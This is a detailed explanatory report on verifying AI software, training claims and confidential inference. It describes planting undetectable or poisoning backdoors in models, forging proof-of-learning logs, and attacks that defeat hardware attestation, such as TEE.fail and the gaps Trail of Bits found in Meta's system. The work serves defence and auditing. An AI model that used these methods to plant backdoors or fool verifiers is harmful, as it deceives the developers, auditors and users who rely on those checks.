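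A rebuilder who started from the same compromised tool would get the same infected programs, so the two builds would match. Changing only the compiler wouldn't help, because the tool would still affect both sides of the comparison. Wheeler proposes treating all such tools as part of the compiler and testing them together. This is sound in principle, but it requires source code and an independent replacement for much more software.

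### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to stop relying on ready-made compilers. Every Linux distribution starts from a *bootstrap seed*, a set of existing programs used to build everything else. Malka and colleagues tampered with the seed in their experiment. The NixOS seed contains about twenty programs, including a complete C compiler, and nobody could realistically read all their instructions.

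The developers of GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, have reduced their seed to a few hundred bytes, according to Malka and colleagues. Written out as pairs of digits and letters, it would fit on a page, so a person can check every instruction by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable program from readable source code, that program builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler. Because this process doesn't start with an existing compiler, there is none to pass on a self-copying backdoor.

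Reviewers still have to read the source code for every stage in between, but they don't need a second compiler that can handle modern source code. A backdoor would have to be in the tiny seed, in readable source code or in the machine that runs the process.

Camlboot is a similar project for the OCaml compiler. pnut, a C compiler described in Reproducible Builds' February report, can start from readable source code and any standard Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Many independent shells exist, so a tester could run the process in several of them and compare the results, which combines this approach with diverse double-compiling.

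Most software has a longer chain behind it. Engelen (2025), in *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO*, rebuilt the installer for NixOS 25.11 almost entirely from source, starting from a 2020 NixOS system. This largely rules out tampering with NixOS's own prebuilt packages since then, but not a backdoor already in the 2020 system. A few components, notably the Go compiler, also came from their developers already compiled. AI systems often include closed-source software for graphics processors, which outsiders can't rebuild.

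### The hardware underneath

All these methods run on a processor that somebody else made. As Wheeler notes, clean software doesn't help if the hardware is subverted. Testers can run the same build on processors from different manufacturers, which makes it less likely that a single hardware backdoor affects every result. But the finished program still has to run on one of those processors, which could itself have a backdoor.

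In principle, diverse double-compiling could apply to chip designs too. In practice, the result is hard to compare with a physical chip, because there is no simple equivalent of checking two files bit for bit. Chip makers also buy parts of their designs from other companies under contracts that often forbid the chip makers to see the details, so they may have no legal way to find out exactly what their own chips should contain.

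In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan presented a sabotaged processor, called A2, with a backdoor that could need as little as one added logic gate. A single employee at a chip factory could have planted it. Three years later, researchers in Switzerland and the United States reported an X-ray technique that might eventually map an entire chip without damaging it. Until something like that becomes routine, anyone who relies on a rebuilt program also has to trust the companies that designed and made the processor.

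## Checking claims about how weights were trained and tested

Repeating a model's training almost never confirms its weights the way rebuilding a program can confirm a published copy. Verifiers therefore need other evidence that a developer trained and tested a model as claimed.

### Why repeating the training rarely helps

One obstacle is cost. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Another obstacle is secrecy, since most developers of open-weight models keep at least some of their data and methods private.

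Even someone with the money and the data would normally end up with different weights, because of the way computers round numbers. Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

- **From left to right:** 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. Adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again.
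- **Small numbers first:** 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

Real processors keep more digits, but training involves a vast number of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum into many parts and combines them in an order that depends on the hardware and how many GPUs share the work. Each training step starts from the slightly different results of the last one, so the differences grow.

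In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how closely retraining reproduces a model's weights by repeating the full training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order. The distance between the old and new weights was 95.5% of the distance between two models trained independently. Deterministic settings in PyTorch, a popular training framework, reduced this only to about 57%. A mismatch after retraining is therefore very weak evidence of dishonesty.

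### Training that gives identical results

Deterministic training gives the same result each time on the same hardware and software. Developers use it to track down faults, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4's training system as deterministic from end to end. Deterministic training can be slow. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one widely used component can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%.

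An auditor with different hardware needs *bitwise reproducibility*, which means getting exactly the same bits on every supported machine. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained this way. Gensyn's software adds numbers in one fixed order on every processor. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes all of them do so. It also calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the number of GPUs doesn't affect it.

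Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every 100 steps, and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on one ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one. The whole run is too long for one machine, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. The run had roughly 85,000 steps at the main batch size. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the audit is strong evidence against hidden data only when volunteers have checked nearly every step. Volunteers also have to rely on Gensyn's own library of mathematical operations, which the company calls proprietary.

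On six machines, training took 5.2 times as long as with ordinary PyTorch, and on one machine it took 6.8 times as long. These figures exclude hashing, which added about six seconds per step and raises the six-machine figure to about 6.7. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn trained its model on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it did worse than OLMo on standard tests.

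*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower overhead by making sums exact instead of fixing their order. In the example above, a computer that kept four digits would get 1.008 in either order, and rounding once at the end would always give 1.01. CertiSum is for training in a 4-bit number format, whose numbers are so short that the hardware's ordinary sums are often already exact. It tests whether they are and recalculates doubtful sums exactly.

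The results matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. On AMD hardware, the method increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs and by up to 77.3% for smaller ones. The matching runs lasted only 200 steps, so a full-length run would be a more convincing test.

### Proof-of-learning

Since repeating a whole run is so expensive, a verifier might repeat only parts of it. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this called *proof-of-learning*, mainly to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else had stolen. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the training settings and the examples used in each step. The verifier then works through the log:

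1. Test whether the starting weights look random. Otherwise, a thief could start from the stolen model and train it for a few more steps.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and select the largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data).
3. Start from the checkpoint before each selected move, repeat the *k* steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

The log passes if the difference always stays below a tolerance that allows for rounding. Short segments keep the rounding differences small. When Jia and colleagues repeated one step at a time, the error was only 0.1% of the distance between independent models.

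Longer segments save storage but need a looser tolerance. A developer who already saves a checkpoint after each epoch needs no extra storage. The amount of computation the verifier needs depends on how much of the training they repeat. The experiments had 390 steps per epoch, so repeating five 12-step segments from each epoch would take about 15% as much computation as the original training.

The scheme catches crude fakes, such as a log that joins two unrelated runs, because the weights jump where the runs meet. Its designers also argued that faking a log would take at least as much work as training the model. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), the original team and a new member disproved this a year later by producing false logs that passed with a small fraction of that work. One kind exploited the tolerance and passed even when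 the verifier repeated every step. Another exploited the rule for selecting segments, so the verifier repeated only genuine training.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove this kind of training check secure without a better understanding of how training works. A pass under the original rules is weak evidence that a training claim is true, because a forger who knows the rules may be able to pass too.

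### Proof-of-training-data

*Proof-of-training-data*, which Choi and colleagues designed, addresses several of these weaknesses. It is meant to show which data a developer used, even if the developer is willing to spend more on a fake than on the training itself. The developer gives the verifier the data, code and checkpoints in confidence and has to calculate a random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₙ) || r)

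Here, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in one example produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. A dishonest developer therefore can't take a finished model, invent a dataset and choose starting weights that lead to the finished ones.

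The verifier also uses the fact that models temporarily do better on text they have just seen. The effect for each segment of the log should be strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it. Choi and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 and on models with up to a billion parameters. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as training, not counting any segments that the verifier decides to repeat.

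| False claim | Evidence against it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The log joins two runs | The weights jump, and the later model hasn't memorised the earlier data | Caught |
| The developer invented some checkpoints | They show no memorisation of the data listed just before them | Caught |
| The developer skipped some of the listed data | Too few of the listed examples show memorisation | Flagged, then confirmed by repeating the segment |
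| The developer added a lot of unlisted data | Repeating an affected segment gives different weights | Caught if the verifier repeats that segment |
| The developer added a little unlisted data in a few places | Possibly none, unless the verifier repeats the right segment | Often missed |

The last row matters most for backdoors. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If unlisted data affected one segment without causing a visible jump, a verifier who repeated three randomly chosen segments would have a 1 in 6 chance of finding it. The false log would pass five times out of six, so a pass would have an evidential weight of only 1.2.

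Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect backdoors from small additions of data, or small direct changes to the weights. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same limitation. The gap is serious because developers now use reinforcement learning for much of the training that shapes a language model's behaviour.

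Another criticism is that a log might fit more than one dataset. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) argued that a developer could replace examples in the log with others that change the weights in almost the same way, and then deny having trained on someone's private records. Choi and colleagues reply that fixing the data order in advance prevents this.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested the published forgeries and found that their errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding differences. A verifier who had measured those differences and set the tolerance accordingly would detect these forgeries. Better forgeries remain possible, and a theoretical result shows that their errors can be made arbitrarily small if each training step uses enough data.

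Suliman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to demand an exact match when the original hardware isn't available. Bitwise-reproducible training would make that demand reasonable, so forgeries that depend on a tolerance for inexact matches would no longer work.

### Training and testing inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program and reports what was loaded. It can provide evidence of how weights were trained or tested without anyone repeating the work or revealing the data. The program hashes its inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs a statement that includes those hashes and identifies the program.

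Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes a system called Laminator that produces several such statements.

| Statement | What the program hashes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | The dataset and the proportions calculated from it | The dataset has the stated make-up |
| Training | The dataset, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights | These weights came from this data and these settings |
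| Evaluation | The test data, the weights and the score | These weights got this score on this test |

If the training and evaluation statements contain the same digest for the weights, the tested model is the one the training run produced.

Laminator ran small classifiers on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE. The training statement added at most 0.32% to the running time, and the evaluation statement at most 0.35%. Laminator's successor, PAL\*M, uses newer Intel and NVIDIA hardware and can handle language models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Datasets for these models often stay on an ordinary disk, where someone could change a file after the program has hashed it, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program loads it.

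This added 5.66% to training time, compared with 0.01% when the whole dataset was in protected memory. It added up to about 10% to evaluation time. Calculating a dataset's make-up took 68% longer according to Asokan, or about 40% according to Duddu, in *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, but it is needed only once per dataset.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety benchmarks. The test runs inside a TEE, so an auditor can confirm the result without the developer handing over a proprietary model. This could help when the two sides don't trust each other, but both still depend on the hardware's maker.

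*CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) proposes similar certificates for cases where repeating the training would take too long. It assumes that the TEE works as intended and excludes physical attacks on it. Duddu also assumes that nobody has leaked the hardware's signing keys. These are substantial assumptions when the developer making the claim also owns the machines.

A signed test score is only as informative as the test. If a TEE signs a statement that a model scored 98% on a safety benchmark, the signature is valid even if the questions were too easy, the developer trained the model on them, or the developer ran twenty benchmarks and published only the best result. It would also be valid if the testing program always reported 98%, so somebody has to read that program. Computation can't settle some questions, such as whether a dataset is suitable, and Laminator leaves these to outside organisations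 that sign their own certificates.

If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the test, but here too rounding can change the result. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the GPUs and on how many requests they processed together. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. The software reduced throughput by about 61.5%, a loss that another team later cut to about 34%. Without such software, a score a few points below the published one is only weak evidence that the developer exaggerated.

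### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

Even a thorough inspection could miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can build certain models so that no efficient algorithm can tell whether they contain a backdoor. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

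| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Nobody can feasibly forge digital signatures |
| The weights and training data | Random Fourier features, a method that learns from randomly chosen wave patterns | The Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, as it is if certain lattice problems are |
| The weights and training data | Simple neural networks with one hidden layer | Finding certain hidden patterns in random data is hard (the sparse PCA and planted clique problems) |

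In the first construction, the model contains a hidden signature check. Someone with the secret key can make a small change to any input so that it passes the check and makes the model give the answer they want. Without the key, finding such an input would mean forging a signature.

In the other two, the developer follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random, and they look random to anyone without the key. The proofs show that a clean inspection report cannot be conclusive for every kind of model. They don't cover the deep networks behind today's language models, so they don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

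The random numbers used in training also matter for training records, because a log could list the right code and data even if the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply these numbers or require proof that the developer generated them fairly. Calculating the seed from the dataset, as in proof-of-training-data, should also leave a developer little room to choose them. These measures work only if the verifier already knows what the training procedure should be. A customer who relies on the developer's expertise to design that procedure is harder to protect.

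*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for a common attack. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, the model has to learn the rule that decides which inputs trigger it. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, so the result is most useful after someone has noticed a problem.

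Another approach is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The program almost never receives the original question, so a wrong answer planted for that question does little harm.

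The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work for models when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The methods assume nothing about the model, which could be entirely malicious. But answers to open-ended questions have no obvious pattern of this kind, so the methods don't yet offer a way to clean a language model.

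### What a complete record says about behaviour

If a developer publishes all its data, code and random seeds, and independent auditors repeat every step and get the same weights, the auditors can rule out undisclosed training data and later changes to the weights. Donaghy and colleagues overstate what this shows when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Nobody can read 400 billion tokens of training text, and even someone who had couldn't reliably predict how the model would answer a new question.

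If an attacker had hidden poisoned documents in the published data, every step would still match, just as a rebuild of xz from its backdoored archive would have matched the infected program. Signed test results add evidence about behaviour, but mainly on inputs like those tested, and an attacker would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try.

Once someone finds a suspicious answer, investigators can search the published data for its cause, remove the documents they suspect and repeat part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. With only a signed set of weights, they could study the behaviour but would have no training data to search.

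## Verifying a remote attestation from protected hardware

A customer can learn a lot about a set of files from signatures, rebuilds and training records, but needs evidence from a remote server's hardware to check whether the server has loaded them. Apple and Meta now run AI services in which the user's phone checks such evidence before it sends anything.

### One attestation, step by step

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them. Offering AI summaries of those messages is therefore awkward, because the models are too large for a phone and have to run on Meta's servers. Meta's solution, described in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), is to run the models in *confidential virtual machines*. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and whoever owns the physical server can normally read everything inside it. In a confidential one, the processor encrypts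 the virtual machine's memory and stops the rest of the server from reading or changing it.

Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Much of the work happens when the virtual machine starts, before any user connects:

1. A small security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the virtual machine's initial image, which contains its firmware, the operating system's kernel, the kernel's settings and some start-up files. The resulting digest is the measurement.
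2. The start-up files contain the expected digest of the rest of the operating system and check it before loading it. Anyone who altered the operating system would have to alter these files too, which would change the measurement.
3. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares the GPU's firmware and settings with reference values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, it shuts down. If they do, it opens an encrypted channel to the GPU.
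4. The virtual machine loads the serving programs, the weights and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). It first checks the digest of each one against a signed entry from a log run by the internet company Cloudflare.

The remaining steps take place each time a phone connects:

5. The phone sends a random number as a challenge.
6. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys. It then requests a quote that covers the measurement, the firmware versions, the new public key, the challenge and the log entries.
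7. The security processor signs the quote with a key specific to that chip.
8. The phone checks the quote and sends the user's request only if every check passes.

| What the phone checks | What it compares it with | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| The certificates for the signing key | AMD's root key, stored in the app | A genuine AMD processor didn't sign the quote |
| The firmware versions | Minimum versions stored in the app | The processor has known security flaws |
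| The challenge | The number the phone just sent | The quote is an old one |
| The public key | The key used for this connection | A different machine is at the other end |
| The measurement and other digests | Signed log entries and a list of withdrawn software | The server loaded unlisted or withdrawn software |

This table omits the GPU because the virtual machine has already checked it. The phone can rely on that check only because the measurement covers the code that performs it. A supplier could instead pass the GPU's report to the customer, who would then also need evidence that this GPU was attached to that virtual machine.

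The firmware check is easy to get wrong. AMD's chip derives its signing key from a secret unique to the chip and from its firmware versions, and AMD's certificate for the key lists those versions. An early version of Meta's system, though designed to avoid self-attestation, ignored the certificate and used the version number that the firmware reported about itself. The security company Trail of Bits found this mistake when it audited the system before launch. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version.

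Intel's equivalent, TDX, differs mainly in how it records the measurements. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that TDX keeps the measurement of the initial image in one register and those of later start-up stages in others. A verifier has to check all the relevant registers, because the first doesn't cover what the machine loaded afterwards.

### Tying the quote to the connection

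A quote is data that anyone can copy, so if the phone checked only the signature and the measurement, an ordinary server could present a quote from a genuine confidential virtual machine and then read everything the phone sent.

Including the public key in the quote prevents this. The phone sets up the connection with that key, and only a machine with the matching private key can complete it. The measured software created the private key inside protected memory, so if the software keeps that key secret, the phone must be connected to the virtual machine that the quote describes.

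The challenge limits the damage if a key leaks. Trail of Bits found that Meta's quotes originally contained neither a challenge nor a timestamp. An attacker who broke into one virtual machine, even briefly, could have saved its quote and private key and impersonated the machine indefinitely from any computer. Meta now puts the phone's random number in every quote. Trail of Bits recommends that designers derive the signed value from the messages the two sides exchange during connection setup, which ties the quote more tightly to that connection.

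### What a valid quote proves

If every check passes, the phone's owner can conclude that a genuine AMD processor, with firmware no older than the required version, loaded an image with this digest. They can also conclude that the resulting virtual machine was running at about the time the phone connected.

The quote identifies the processor's make but not its location. AMD sells processors to anyone, so an attacker could produce a valid quote on a machine at home. Meta therefore also publishes a list of authorised processors in the log. The time shows when the signature was made, and the virtual machine may have loaded the image days earlier, although Meta says it restarts its virtual machines regularly.

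A valid quote leaves out several things that matter to a user:

- **Later changes.** As with a TPM, the measurement stays the same if an intruder alters the running software.
- **Bugs.** Faulty code has a digest like any other, and a server running it passes every check.
- **Unmeasured inputs.** The virtual machine may read settings or other data from the host that the measurement doesn't cover.
- **Weights.** If the virtual machine loads them after start-up, the measurement doesn't identify them. Some other part of the quote has to.
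- **Permitted behaviour.** The measured software may send data elsewhere because its developers designed it to.

Unmeasured inputs caused some of the worst problems in Meta's system. Trail of Bits found that the virtual machine read a settings file after the processor had taken the measurement. A malicious employee could have used that file to make the virtual machine load additional code that copied every message. The measurement also didn't cover the tables in which the host describes the available hardware. A malicious host could have listed fake devices there and used them to read protected memory.

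The quote would have stayed valid in both cases, so a pass had an evidential weight of 1 against an insider who knew about either gap. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and decided to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits attributes the issues to implementation mistakes rather than faults in the underlying technology, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes. Customers should therefore ask any supplier of an attested service who has audited it and whether the report is public.

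Web search in WhatsApp is an example of permitted behaviour. When a question needs recent information, the model writes a search query, and the virtual machine sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta limits this to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters, doesn't attach the user's identity, shows the queries to the user and lets them turn the feature off. These limits are sensible, but some of what a user writes can still leave the protected machine while every attestation check passes, and a user would learn this from the documentation and the app rather than from the quote.

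### Where reference values come from

Hardware makers are best placed to supply reference values for their own firmware, and NVIDIA publishes them for its GPUs through an online service. For most other software, the supply of reference values is poor. A 2026 essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk blames this gap for the limited use of measured start-up on ordinary computers. Makers shipped millions of machines with the necessary chips, but nobody built a system for distributing the correct values. The essay also cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as the main obstacle to adopting confidential computing.

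If a server could have any of five firmware versions, four bootloaders, ten kernels and three sets of settings, there would be 600 legitimate final values. A confidential service can avoid much of this variation by packaging its software as one fixed image. The company that operates the service usually builds that image, so it also supplies the reference value that the attestation is checked against.

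Suppose a supplier states on its website that its servers run software with the digest 71d0…, and a customer receives a valid quote containing 71d0…. The customer now knows that the supplier is running the software it said it would run, but has only the supplier's word for what that software does. It could save every conversation and still match the published digest. The Trusted Computing Group similarly points out that an unexplained digest gives customers no protection if a government forces a cloud company to install compromised software.

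An independent verifier solves only part of this problem. Intel, for instance, sells a service that checks quotes for customers. Unmitigated Risk argues that this breaks the circularity of a cloud company checking its own machines. The service does stop the cloud company from faking the result. But the verifier also needs a reference value, and if the supplier provides it without other evidence, the customer learns nothing more about what the software does.

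Reference values also have to expire. An image with a newly discovered flaw still matches its old log entry, so an attacker might try to run it again. Meta's log entries last for weeks for the base image and months for models. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and each signed copy is valid for 24 hours.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. The original servers use Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives a fairly complete answer to the problem of reference values.

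Apple puts the measurements of all the software that runs on these servers in a public transparency log and promises to publish the software image for every production build. The user's device requests a set of available servers, checks their attested measurements against the log, and sends nothing to a server running an unlisted build. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass this check can read it. This ties the request to the attested machines, as the connection key does in Meta's design.

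Researchers can examine the published images and use Apple's tools to run a slightly modified version of the server software on a Mac. Apple pays for reports of serious flaws. Researchers have the same image that the log entry describes, so they don't need a reproducible build to match the image to the entry. However, they have to work largely from compiled code because Apple publishes only some of the source.

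Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher used these tools to find a flaw in the code that sets up the servers, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. A server with the flaw could have passed attestation, since the faulty code was part of what Apple had published. The discovery also shows that outsiders examine the images.

Apple can wait up to 90 days after logging a build before releasing its image, so a malicious build could handle requests for that long before any outsider could study it. The log would preserve the evidence, but that wouldn't help people whose data the build had already copied.

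The phone also can't tell whether someone tampered with a server's hardware before Apple installed it. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It issues the certificate that phones require only after these steps. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) includes an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of Apple's controls over this provisioning system for the year to April 2026. Such an examination is useful evidence about procedures that a processor can't measure, but it is an auditor's judgement, which users' devices can't check.

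Another weakness is that Apple designs the server chips, writes the server software and makes the devices that check the attestations. In June 2026, it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the system runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data if compromised. Apple also keeps a similar log of all the Google hardware in the system.

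Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software underneath the virtual machines so that it could be inspected too. Apple said at launch that it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so a claim about the system in June 2026 might have been weaker than the same claim later.

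### Keeping the weights secret as well

Apple's and Meta's systems mainly protect users' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a general design that can also protect a developer's weights from the cloud company that hosts them. The paper addresses situations where the developer, the user and the cloud company don't trust one another.

The protected machine starts with a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so anyone can inspect it. The weights arrive encrypted. To obtain the key that decrypts them, the loader creates a temporary key pair and sends a quote containing the public key to the developer's key management service. The service checks the quote, encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this loader can decrypt it, and sends it back. A user's device can separately check a quote before sending a prompt.

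This arrangement works well for the developer, but the user can't tell from the loader's measurement which model it loaded, because the same loader can run many different models. A supplier could substitute a cheaper model without changing the measurement. To rule this out, the loader would have to hash the weights and include their digest in the quote, much as Meta's system includes log entries for its models.

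For an open-weight model, the customer could then take the reference value from the developer's signed manifest instead of relying on the supplier's word. This would nearly prove the supplier's claim in the first example, that it serves a particular model unmodified. A quantized copy would fail the comparison. For a closed model, a user could confirm that two sessions used the same weights but would have nothing independent to compare them with. Meta's models and system prompts have this limitation, since Meta logs their digests but keeps the contents private.

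Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that if the developer alone builds the loader, the user and the cloud company can't be sure that it matches the source code they read. Possible remedies are a reproducible build, a detailed comparison of the loader with its source, or a ready-made loader that a third party has built and others have checked.

Control of the key service matters just as much. If the service runs in an ordinary cloud account, an intruder with administrator access could change its rules and obtain the decryption key without presenting any quote. To prevent this, the design offers the options of running the service on the developer's own machines or inside the protected environment, though both are harder to build.

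The GPU also needs protection in this design. An H100 can produce its own attestation and exchange encrypted data with the processor. The supplier can reserve a chip without those features for the confidential virtual machine, but data then travels to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". Protected AI chips are becoming more common. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described Google's first confidential TPU. The TPU is Google's own AI chip, and the confidential version works alongside AMD processors.

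### When the operator checks its own quotes

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. The service resembles Apple's and Meta's, but the user's phone doesn't verify the hardware's quote. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed the system for Google on behalf of the security company NCC Group. They explain that the phone encrypts its data with a public key built into its software. Google's internal key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server that has an authorisation token. Another internal Google service issues the token after checking the server's quote.

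The reference values are also internal. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes digests of its server programs in a ledger. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

| Design | Who checks the quote | What outsiders can inspect | How the operator could run altered software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Images of every production build, within 90 days | List the altered build in the public log, or change the software on users' devices |
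| Meta's Private Processing | The WhatsApp app | Programs, if Meta accepts the researcher as eligible; only digests for models and prompts | List the altered build in Cloudflare's log, or change the app |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The key service, and the user's device if the supplier encrypts prompts all the way to the protected machine | The loader, if its source is open | Add hidden functions while building the loader, if nobody else checks the build |
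| Google's Private AI Compute, at launch | Google's internal service | Digests of server programs | Issue a token to an altered server |

Meta's log is simpler than Apple's. Meta notes that the log lacks the tree of linked digests that transparency logs normally use to prove that nobody has removed an entry. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare to maintain the log honestly. But Cloudflare is a separate company, so Meta can't add or remove entries by itself.

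In Apple's and Meta's systems, the company being checked also writes the software that does the checking, so it could remove a check in an update without telling users. If it sent that update to everyone, researchers might catch the change, because they can examine a phone app much more easily than a server in a locked building. An altered version sent to one person would be harder to notice.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's system gives strong protection against a rogue employee, and that data could reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They consider this power unavoidable because Google makes the chips that process the data and could in theory add a way to extract it. They are right that attestation can't remove the need to trust a chip's maker, but secretly redesigning a chip would take far more time and people than issuing a false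 token, which they suggest Google could do. A phone that checked the quote against a public log would block the false-token method.

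## Judging an attestation when the operator can reach the hardware

A quote is convincing only if the processor has kept its signing key secret from everyone, including the company that owns the server. A company that attests its own servers can usually open them and attach equipment. The makers of protected processors try to keep out hostile software, even a compromised operating system, but they exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees. In autumn 2025, researchers published three of these attacks that a hobbyist could afford. Many users had accepted the exclusion because they believed such attacks needed a laboratory and very expensive tools.

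### TEE.fail

The most serious of these is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025. They placed a small device between a server's memory module and its slot to record data passing to and from the processor. The device reads DDR5, the type of memory in the latest servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the equipment cost under $1,000, against about $170,000 in earlier work, and that the only tools they needed were tweezers and a simple soldering iron. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the operating system, but a server's owner normally does.

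The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, so the device receives only ciphertext. But the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone who sees a ciphertext repeat can tell, without decrypting it, that the processor stored the same value again. A signing program handles its private key in small pieces, and enough of these repetitions can reveal the whole key.

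Intel's earlier protected processors for PCs didn't have this weakness. Intel gave up their stronger encryption when it moved the technology to servers, where it wanted to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's internal software can change this on existing chips.

The consequences differ between manufacturers:

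- **Intel:** The team extracted the key that Intel certifies as belonging to one genuine processor. The machine had all its security updates and the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest rating. With that key, the team could sign any quote it liked, for software that had never run in a TEE.
- **AMD:** The team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography program, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. This exposes a customer's secrets, but it isn't the same as stealing the key that signs AMD's quotes.
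- **NVIDIA:** The team didn't have to break the GPU. It presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as its own, with forged Intel quotes to support it. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

A customer of that language model would have seen every check pass while the operator could read every prompt. The same problem affects any design in which the processor's quote is the customer's only evidence about the GPU.

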